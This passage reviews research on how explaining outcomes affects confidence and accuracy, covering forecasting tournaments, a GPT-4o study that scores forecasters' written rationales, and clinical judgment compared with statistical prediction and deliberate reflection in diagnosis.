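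The reasons people wrote also suggest why asking for reasons both for and against an answer might fail. When people wrote one of each, the reason against often only qualified the reason for. Even people who had listed every reason they could think of did not use them evenly. In the first experiment, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength they assigned to their first reason for the chosen answer, but about zero with the strength of the reasons against it.

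*Known Unknowns* (2015) still credits "consider the alternative" with reducing overconfidence, along with appointing a team member to argue the other side. But *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that researchers have had difficulty replicating the original experiment. It also gives two explanations of overconfidence that don't involve neglecting evidence. Researchers may have picked unusually tricky questions. Or people may have an accurate sense of how likely they are to be right but report it with random error, so that many of the answers they call certain are ones they were less sure of. If either explanation is right, a remedy that merely lowers confidence will appear to help on hard questions but do harm on easy ones.

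Sieck and colleagues found evidence that people fix on one answer. Participants chose an answer, then judged each option separately, as though it were the only one they had seen, and gave it a probability from 0% to 100%. Confidence and overconfidence both fell. Judging the options separately may be easier than giving reasons against one's own choice, because people only have to consider why the other option might be true.

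Telling people to be unbiased seems to help less than leading them to consider the opposite of what they believe. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 people on how they weigh new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of somebody's personality. Some participants were led to consider possibilities that contradicted their beliefs. Hirt and Markman report that this reduced the bias, whereas warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not. Motivation may still matter. In an experiment by Schuette and Fazio (1995), which Hirt and Markman also cite, the bias disappeared among people who expected their judgments to be compared with experts' and expected to justify them to other participants.

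### Explaining a second outcome

Hirt and Markman asked whether the second possibility has to be the opposite of the first. In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had answered questions about taking risks. The answers showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. On average, the first group rated the link 10.1 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), the second group rated it 5.9, and students who explained nothing rated it 8.2.

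Students who explained two of the possible relationships, including "no link", gave averages between 8.2 and 8.9 whichever two they explained. They weren't simply choosing a midpoint between the two, since those who explained a negative link and no link gave about the same average as those who explained a positive link and no link. They were also no less confident in their answers. Many gave reasons that mentioned relationships they hadn't been asked to explain, which suggests that the second explanation had prompted them to consider other possibilities.

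In the second study, 548 students read about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Those who explained a convincing win by one team favoured that team. Students who explained both a close win and a convincing win by the same team did not favour it, even though they remembered facts more favourable to that team than did students who had explained nothing. This supports Koehler's account over the idea that people judge by whatever facts come to mind most easily. Explaining two different wins by the same team seems to have reminded students that the match could go in several ways.

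A third study shows when the method fails. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball followers read scouting reports on the seven teams in a National League division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Most had first explained an Expos victory, and some had then explained a victory by another team. The last column gives the average finishing place they predicted for the Philadelphia Phillies.

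| Victories explained | Chance given to the Expos | Expected place of the Phillies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team of the person's choice | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

The Marlins were in their first season, and nobody expected them to win. People who explained a Marlins victory as well as an Expos victory stayed about as confident in the Expos as people who explained only the Expos victory. The Cardinals and the Cubs were believable winners, and explaining a victory by either brought ratings of the Expos back to about their level without any story. That explanation did not make people expect the Cardinals or the Cubs to finish noticeably higher. Instead, it reminded them of the Phillies, who were leading the division at the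 time. Each group had about 19 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but across the groups that explained a second team's victory, the less plausible people found that team, the higher they rated the Expos.

A rival story can also fail because it is hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for a contradicting reason and had to drop 11 who wrote only or mostly supporting ones. If people take difficulty as a sign that an outcome is unlikely, a failed attempt could even strengthen the first story. Earlier work that Hirt and Markman cite found that imagining a disease could make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it was to imagine. Recalling 12 examples of anything is hard, and in another experiment, people who had to recall 12 times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall 12 times they had not.

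Asking people for a long list of reasons against a forecast might therefore backfire, whereas one believable alternative might be enough. Letting people think of the alternatives themselves may work even better. The baseball followers who chose their own second team did as well as any group, and Hirt and Markman mention a 1994 experiment in which Koehler found that people who generated their own hypotheses were less overconfident than people who only judged one the researcher supplied.

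### Scoring the predictions against events

Most of these experiments measure how much a story changes a belief, and the change can make the belief more accurate. Carroll's students who imagined Carter winning the 1976 election made the better prediction, but only because Carroll had asked them to imagine the candidate who went on to win.

The Brier score makes it possible to say when such a shift is worthwhile. Suppose a story raises a forecast from *p* to *p* + *d*, and events of this kind happen a share *q* of the time. Then

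expected change in the Brier score = *d*² + 2*d*(*p* − *q*)

The story helps only if this change is negative, which happens when *q* is greater than *p* + *d*/2, the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. The story about the Expos raised their estimated chance of finishing first from 46% to 69%. That increase would improve the score only if teams in their position finished first more than 57% of the time.

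We can estimate *d* well from these experiments but learn little about *q*, because the researchers chose which outcome each person explained. If half the participants explain "yes" and half explain "no", and the stories move their forecasts equally far in opposite directions, the average score gets worse by exactly *d*² whichever outcome occurs. A working forecaster chooses which story to tell, and if that choice reflects knowledge, the explained outcome may happen often enough to justify the extra confidence.

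The estimates of people who told no story can't be assumed to be accurate either. The baseball followers in that group gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they expected the Phillies, who went on to win the division, to finish slightly higher. If the Phillies also deserved at least 46%, at most 8% remained for five other teams, four of which the group considered fairly plausible winners. Support theory predicts this kind of overestimate for any outcome people focus on. Explaining a second winner removed the effect of the first story but not the initial overestimate. In the firefighter study, too, a second explanation brought students back to the belief that risk-takers do better, although the files showed no link.

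Koriat and colleagues scored people's answers to trivia questions, where the answer was fixed and the evidence was already in people's memories. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tried the same remedy on real forecasts. They asked US lawyers with a case due for trial to state the minimum outcome they would consider a win and the probability of achieving it. Some lawyers first had to explain why they might fail. The researchers later learned how 481 of the cases had ended.

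On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goals, and they met them in 57% of cases. Average confidence was 64.3% both for the 212 lawyers who had to give reasons first and for the other 269. In both groups, lawyers who put their chances above 60% were clearly overconfident. The groups differed only at the bottom of the scale, where lawyers who gave reasons were well calibrated and the others were too pessimistic, but just 65 lawyers gave forecasts that low.

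Perhaps the lawyers learned nothing new from the task, since anyone preparing for a trial has already thought about what could go wrong. Some may not have tried very hard, and 18 of those in the reasons group gave no reason. Of the lawyers who did give reasons, only about 3% began with the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved, while a quarter began with the judge or jury. The lawyers also reported their own results inaccurately. When the researchers asked them afterwards, without reminding them of what they had originally said, 66% claimed to have met their goal.

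## Written reasons and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score every forecast against what happened, rather than relying on forecasters' own reports of their accuracy. When forecasters also write rationales, researchers can check which kinds of reasons go with good scores.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and the break-up of Canada

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political experts' forecasts with what happened. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas. The book reports that the foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. When an outcome surprised them, the foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and the hedgehogs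 by 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

Hedgehogs and foxes also explained themselves differently. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Dan Gardner and Tetlock associate hedgehogs with the word "moreover" and foxes with "however". A hedgehog's reasons all support one conclusion, as the events in a tidy causal story do. According to CXO Advisory, even the most foxlike experts were much less accurate than formal statistical models.

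Tetlock's experts became less accurate after writing out scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence, and imagining more futures ought to help if foxes do better because they consider more possibilities. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Accuracy fell because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and lost less accuracy.

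Support theory predicts this kind of inflation, because each scenario unpacks an outcome into specific ways it could happen. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, a second believable story cancelled the effect of the first, but Tetlock's experts worked through many detailed stories, and every outcome seemed more likely to them. Dividing each probability by 1.58 would have brought the total back to 100%, turning a forecast of 30% into 19%. This would restore the original forecasts only if every story had inflated its outcome in the same proportion, but vivid stories probably inflate theirs more.

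*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes a proposal to combine scenarios with probability forecasts, although many scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used Tetlock's older data to score forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national boundaries.

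### Training in scenarios and training in probability

A later tournament included a randomized experiment comparing the two approaches. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, sponsored the tournament, in which five university teams forecast world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned forecasters to a course in scenarios, a course in probability, each lasting about 45 minutes, or no course.

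The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that it covered the drivers of events and the best and worst cases. It also warned against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The probability course taught people to start from similar past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

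Both courses helped. In the first year, forecasters with scenario training beat untrained forecasters by about 0.20 standard deviations, and those with probability training beat those with scenario training by about another 0.14. These effect sizes are converted from the published *t* statistics. The differences are small. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen forecaster with probability training would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 60% of the time. In the second year, probability training beat no training by about 0.29 standard deviations, even though some people in the untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before.

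The next table groups first-year Brier scores by when people made their forecasts. Each figure is a simple average over people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and people who worked in teams. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original formula, so the table halves their scores to match the scale used so far.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
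|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.138 |
| Scenarios | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters may not yet have thought of the ways an event could happen. It had almost no effect in the middle two weeks, whereas probability training helped throughout. Across all forecasts, training improved both calibration and resolution.

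Starting from past cases can still fail on a particular question. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, but one surprise is weak evidence against a method that scored better over the whole year.

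Each course combined several lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from imagining scenarios or from the warning about totals. It also compared kinds of training, not kinds of rationale.

### How a language model scored 55,463 rationales

An earlier study, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020), compared the writing of the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on a public forecasting site. The best wrote more about the past, expressed more uncertainty and quoted outside sources more often. The worst wrote more about the present and future, and phrases such as "there will be" were associated with low skill. "However" and "also" were both associated with high skill, though Gardner and Tetlock would expect this only of "however".

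*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Karvetski and others that trained a program to detect comparisons with similar past cases. These comparisons were among the strongest correlates of a forecaster's accuracy. The 2026 study used a language model instead because programs of this kind needed a separate design for each type of reasoning.

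Karvetski and colleagues took rationales from all four years of the Good Judgment Project. They kept the first rationale each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words. They then described sixty reasoning patterns and, for most of them, predicted whether the pattern would go with better or worse forecasts.

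For each rationale, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the question, the rules for settling it, the forecast, the rationale and descriptions of all sixty patterns. It scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. In one example from the paper, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, reasoning that time was running out and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

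Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. One was splitting a problem into parts, solving each part and combining the answers, so the study provides almost no evidence about that kind of structured rationale. They combined the other fifty into a composite score with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful predictors to zero. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every rationale had a score.

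The accuracy measure for a single forecast was how far its Brier score beat that of the median of up to 11 recent forecasts by other people. The composite correlated at 0.19 with this measure, compared with 0.06 for the older text methods. When accuracy was averaged over a season for each forecaster, the correlations were 0.51 for the composite and 0.39 for the older methods. The figure for single forecasts is lower partly because one outcome is a noisy test, since even a well-judged forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten.

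### Causes, statistics and simplification

GPT-4o labeled 77% of the rationales as containing causal reasoning and only 19% as containing statistical reasoning. Forecasters apparently think about causes with little encouragement. To count as causal, a rationale had to identify at least one driver of the outcome and use it in the forecast; to count as statistical, it had to use past events or data, for example by working out a base rate.

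No pattern in the analytical group, which includes both of these, had a negative correlation with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues plot the separate correlations without giving their values, but they do give each pattern's weight in the composite. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when that pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the other patterns' scores stay the same. The two columns use different units.

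| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Scenario reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Statistics and causes together | 0 | 0 |
| Inside view | 0 | −0.027 |
| Simplification | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Forecast matches rationale | 0.023 | 0.046 |

A pattern can receive a negative weight in a regression even if it has no negative correlation with accuracy. Causal reasoning may often appear alongside facts and attention to deadlines, which go with better forecasts. Once the regression accounts for those, causal reasoning is associated with slightly worse forecasts. An older word-counting method also gives causal words small negative weights at both levels, but it used the same forecasts, so it is not independent evidence.

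A zero coefficient doesn't show that considering several scenarios is useless. When patterns overlap, LASSO may keep one and drop another that carries much the same information. Statistical reasoning, for example, overlaps with the pattern that requires both statistics and causes.

Simplification (reducing a complex situation to a simplistic one) and the inside view (here, ignoring past cases) have the larger negative weights. A forecaster can give a cause without doing either. The results suggest that a causal story is a bad sign mainly when the rationale contains nothing else or when the forecaster is too sure of the story.

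These labels depend on the prompt. When Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore a sample of 500 rationales for one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only about 60% of its scores stayed the same. It now found clear simplification in 341 of the 500 and a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497. Seeing all the descriptions together apparently helped it distinguish the patterns. With the full list, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed moderately well, and Gemini's scores predicted accuracy about as well as GPT-4o's.

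The outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015 in GPT-4o's training data might also have led it to mark down the reasoning behind wrong forecasts. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to forecasts on questions that closed in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so training on the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

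### Why weak forecasts are easier to find

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest-scoring group to −0.04 in the third. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. Among forecasters, the largest gain also came in the bottom third, though accuracy kept rising above that.

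Part of the reason may lie in the scoring. Suppose the crowd's forecast is *c*, the forecaster's is *f*, and events of this kind happen a share *q* of the time. Then

expected gain over the crowd = (*c* − *q*)² − (*f* − *q*)²

When the crowd's forecast is already close, a forecaster who departs from it can lose much more accuracy than they can gain. If the crowd says 20% for events that happen 10% of the time, a forecaster who says 10% has an average squared error only 0.01 lower than the crowd's. The error of a forecaster who says 60% is 0.24 higher.

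Readers can also spot some faults in a rationale more easily than they can spot skill. They can see that a forecaster has ignored the past or written "almost certain" beside a forecast of 55%, but it is harder to tell from 35 words whether the forecaster picked the right past cases or adjusted by the right amount. In the egg recall, o3's answer would probably have scored highly for statistical reasoning, even though it misapplied the base rate.

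The composite is therefore more useful for screening than for choosing the best forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues used it to select forecasts on each question, the median forecast improved little, probably because a median already limits the influence of extreme forecasts. Ranking people by their past accuracy, or by the average quality of their rationales, worked better. Past accuracy best predicted a forecaster's accuracy in the next season, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.55 for rationale quality, but it isn't available for newcomers.

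### What human raters rewarded

In the tournament's fourth season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. The raters had worked on the same questions and used a checklist from the project's training. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

The average rating correlated at just 0.07 with a forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the composite. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's length, yet length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts, either in this sample (−0.03) or in the full set (less than 0.01 in absolute value). Raters recognised many good and bad patterns but weighted them badly. For example, they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign in a regression on accuracy.

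The comparison was not quite fair to the raters, because they saw only the rationales, while GPT-4o also saw the probabilities. The composite gave its largest positive weight to whether the rationale and probability matched. For forecasters, the gap between the ratings (0.40) and the composite (0.50) was also smaller and could have been due to chance.

On the 2025 questions, helpfulness ratings of rationales predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did (0.19 against 0.16), but the composite still better predicted the accuracy of forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). Rationale length was the best single predictor of the helpfulness ratings, and its square root correlated with them at 0.53. People seem to prefer long rationales more consistently than they fail to spot good forecasts.

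### Good reasons or good forecasters

Written reasons could correlate with accuracy because good reasoning improves forecasts, or because people who forecast well for other reasons also write better rationales. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants in the same tournament, Mellers, Tetlock and others found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. Any of these could also improve someone's writing.

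Such a common cause could produce the whole correlation. Suppose skill has a correlation of 0.71 with both accuracy and the quality of rationales, and neither of those affects the other. Accuracy and rationale quality will still have a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50, almost exactly what Karvetski and colleagues found for forecasters. In that case, telling a weak forecaster to imitate a strong one's rationales would not improve accuracy.

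A forecaster may also choose 2% by instinct and then look for reasons, or leave out the most important consideration because it is hard to put into words. Writing a rationale was optional, and forecasters who wrote at least ten in a season were somewhat more accurate than average, but they may have been more motivated. Every forecast in the analysis came with a rationale, so the data can't show whether asking for one helps.

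Among newcomers assigned at random, the probability course clearly changed the reasons people wrote but did not reliably improve their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had taken the course with 199 who had taken none. The trained forecasters used more statistical reasoning, more facts and more combinations of statistics with causes, even after allowing for their longer rationales. Average accuracy was almost the same in both groups, differing by 0.01 standard deviations. However, a sample of this size could easily miss a benefit of 0.1, and Mellers and colleagues had found a larger one among all forecasters in the second year.

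## Clinical judgment by professionals and by language models

Doctors and psychologists usually know far more about a case than a tournament forecaster can fit into 35 words. They have the patient's history, test results and often a conversation with them, so they have plenty of material for a causal story.

### A longer case history

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested how extra information about a person affects judgments about them. Thirty-two judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, read about a 29-year-old man in four stages. They began with a few facts about his present life, then read about his childhood, his school and college years, and finally his time in the army and afterwards. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, choosing from five answers to each, and estimated how likely they were to be right.

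| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present life | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood | 23% | 39% |
| School and college | 28% | 46% |
| Army and after | 28% | 53% |

The judges did little better at any stage than the 20% they would have got right by guessing, but their confidence rose by 20 points. They also changed fewer answers as they read on, perhaps because they were interpreting new facts to fit the view they had already formed.

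Oskamp didn't ask anyone to write a story. The low scores suggest that the man's history contained little that could answer the questions. The judges could have noticed this and kept their confidence near 30%, but they seem to have assumed that a fuller picture of him would help them predict him better.

### Statistical rules and the broken leg

In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistics about a group applied to its individual members. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one of them does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought that each delinquent was certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that psychologists should study the individual to find out which.

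The argument helps a forecaster only if somebody can tell the two kinds of delinquent apart. If the base rate is 80%, a forecaster who predicts 80% for everyone gets a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a clinician instead predicts 100% for four-fifths of them and 0% for the rest, but chooses no better than chance. The clinician will be wrong about 32% of them and score 0.32, which is twice as bad.

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing clinical judgment, in which a person weighs the information, with statistical prediction, in which an equation or a table does. The clinicians were clearly more accurate in at most one of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the results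 were counted, statistical methods were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to ties.

Clinicians and formulas predict about equally well in a large share of the studies comparing them, so a clinician who ignores the formula will often do no harm, but the formula is usually cheaper. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the formal method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the informal one.

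These comparisons don't isolate the effect of stories. A formula would have an advantage from consistency alone, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts and a tired clinician may not. Consistency removes one source of the variance in Shmueli's formula.

Meehl also gave clinicians their best reply, which is that a causal detail can justify overriding a rule. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and it is right nine weeks in ten. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have shaped the formula's data, but a person knows that a leg in a cast makes it hard to go out.

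However, a clinician has to be fairly good at recognising such details. Suppose the clinician lowers the forecast from 90% to zero whenever the professor seems to have a broken leg, and is right in a share *t* of those cases. In the rest, the professor still goes to the cinema nine times in ten, so the overall share of visits is 0.9 × (1 − *t*). The new forecast improves the Brier score only if that share is below 0.45, the midpoint between the two forecasts, so *t* must be greater than one-half. A plaster cast is easily reliable enough, but a patient's evasive manner probably isn't.

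### Interviews with random answers

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, even though an interview is an obvious place to look for a "broken leg", an unusual fact that a formula would miss. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) describes a case from 1979, when a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of their interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, they had done as well as the students the school had preferred.

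Dana and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out whether interviews can make predictions worse. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's previous average and that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most also used the same kind of background information to predict the grades of a student they had not met.

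The predictions correlated at 0.61 with the actual grades without an interview and at 0.31 with one. The share of the variation in grades that the predictions accounted for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 37% to 10%. Interviewers who had repeated the previous average as their prediction would have reached a correlation of 0.65.

In some of the interviews, the student being interviewed secretly stopped answering truthfully after a break halfway through, and instead chose each answer using the first letters of the question's last two words. The answer was "yes" if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers who received these effectively random answers thought they had learned at least as much as those who received honest ones, and their predictions were no less accurate.

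Dana and colleagues attribute the results to two separate processes. In the first, "sensemaking", interviewers can make sense of almost any answer, for instance by revising their impression and asking another question until the replies fit. This keeps their confidence high. In the second, "dilution", irrelevant information makes people give less weight to good information. Dilution could lower accuracy even in someone who formed no story about the student, so the experiment doesn't show that sensemaking caused the worse predictions.

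The interviews also harmed predictions less consistently than they inspired confidence. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions correlated at 0.28 with the grades, against 0.26 for students they had not watched, so the interviews made little difference. When Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, predictions were still better without interviews, but the first study had only seven grade averages to predict and the second only eight, so a few unusual students could easily have changed the result.

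The viewers were also poor at recognising random answers. Dana and colleagues told them that half the recordings contained such answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched random answers, 19 thought the answers were honest. In a third study, participants preferred an interview they knew contained random answers to no interview.

### The diagnoses nobody listed

A doctor who has settled on a good account of a patient's illness may give too little weight to diagnoses that nobody has mentioned. Support theory predicts this, and Redelmeier and colleagues tested it on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group gave probabilities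 for the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

Doctors given the short list assigned 50% to "none of the above". When the longer list named three of the possibilities this covered, the same possibilities received a combined 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Since each doctor's figures had to add up to 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have fallen only from about 19% to 15%, so the longer list did not reduce both diagnoses by the same proportion.

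The doctors certainly knew of appendicitis, but they may not have thought of it when they read the short list. A second experiment ruled out this explanation. Fifty-two experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
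| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The doctors knew that the patient might live for three years or for twelve, but each one gave too much weight to whichever period the question named. The average estimate for each of the four periods was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When medical students estimated only the chances that the same patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their averages added up to 99%.

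The wording affected treatment as well. Another 148 students considered a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other, more serious conditions. The patient was invented, so it is impossible to know which group was right, and a longer list could lead doctors to order useless scans. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare diagnoses described in equal detail.

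### Findings for and against several diagnoses

Silvia Mamede and others have developed a procedure called deliberate reflection that does something similar for a whole case. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected but are absent. The doctor then proposes alternative diagnoses and makes the same three lists for each.

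A doctor who suspected an ectopic pregnancy in the woman at Stanford would count her abdominal pain as evidence for it. The doctor would also expect a late period, but after only four weeks hers was hardly late. The doctor would then do the same for appendicitis, which fits the pain equally well.

A single causal story has no obvious place for the last two lists, although they may contain the most useful evidence. When a doctor compares diagnoses A and B, each finding multiplies the odds by a ratio:

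new odds of A against B = old odds × P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)

Suppose diagnosis A starts out four times as likely as diagnosis B. A symptom that occurs in 90% of patients with A fits a story about A well, but if it also occurs in 80% of patients with B, it raises the odds only from 4 to 4.5. Now suppose another symptom occurs in 90% of patients with A and 20% of those with B, and this patient doesn't have it. Its absence is one-eighth as likely with A as with B, so it alone lowers the odds from 4 to 0.5. If A and B are the only candidates, the probability of A drops from 80% to 33%. Koehler pointed out that people who explain only A never make this comparison.

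The trials of reflection have had mixed results. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, found that reflection improved the diagnosis of complex cases and made no difference to simple ones. Later experiments used cases designed to mislead. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 trainee doctors read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and, six hours later, diagnosed patients in a seemingly unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease but were something else, compared with 0.70 on similarly misleading cases when they had read about a different disease.

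In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and others tested whether reflection corrects diagnostic errors caused by availability bias. Second-year trainees made more errors when a case resembled one they had recently seen. Reviewing the case again with the reflection procedure tended to correct these errors, and it made both first- and second-year trainees more accurate. But the trainees had already diagnosed these cases once, so any second look might have helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) raises the same doubt about Mamede's work with trainees, noting that the benefit may have come from less bias or simply from more time.

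Misleading cases also flatter any method that makes people reconsider. Let *a* be the share of first diagnoses that are right, *f* the share of wrong ones that reflection corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

change in the share of correct diagnoses = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

If reflection corrects 30% of wrong first diagnoses (*f* = 0.3) and spoils 5% of right ones (*s* = 0.05), it raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when half of the first diagnoses are right. It lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when 90% are right, which may be why Mamede and colleagues found no benefit on simple cases. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the doctors Steven Pauker and John Wong objected that reflection takes time and "must be applied selectively to be practical". To apply it selectively, doctors would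 need to know in advance which of their first impressions to distrust.

Medical students seem to gain less from deliberate reflection than doctors do. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 fourth- and fifth-year students to diagnose invented cases. Students who followed a short or long version of guided reflection were no more accurate than those who relied on first impressions. In one of Mamede's experiments, described in the emergency medicine review, deliberate thought improved trainee doctors' diagnoses of complex cases but made students' diagnoses worse. Students may know too little to think of a believable alternative, and a weak alternative may help them no more than the story about the Florida Marlins helped the baseball followers.

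Two reviews by researchers who study the method partly support this. In *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) found that the benefits were largest when the instructions made doctors confront the evidence in the case, while other forms of reflection had contradictory results. In their later review, *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), they concluded that how useful reflection is depends on how difficult the problem is relative to the doctor's knowledge. They also called for research on whether it helps in real practice and said that nobody yet knows exactly how it works.

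Reflection may help doctors by making them recall how diseases differ, in which case studying the differences beforehand might also help. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had 91 trainees in Brazil compare either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. The trainees later saw a case of one disease, then a similar-looking case of another. Those who had not compared the relevant diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the first diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40% lower.

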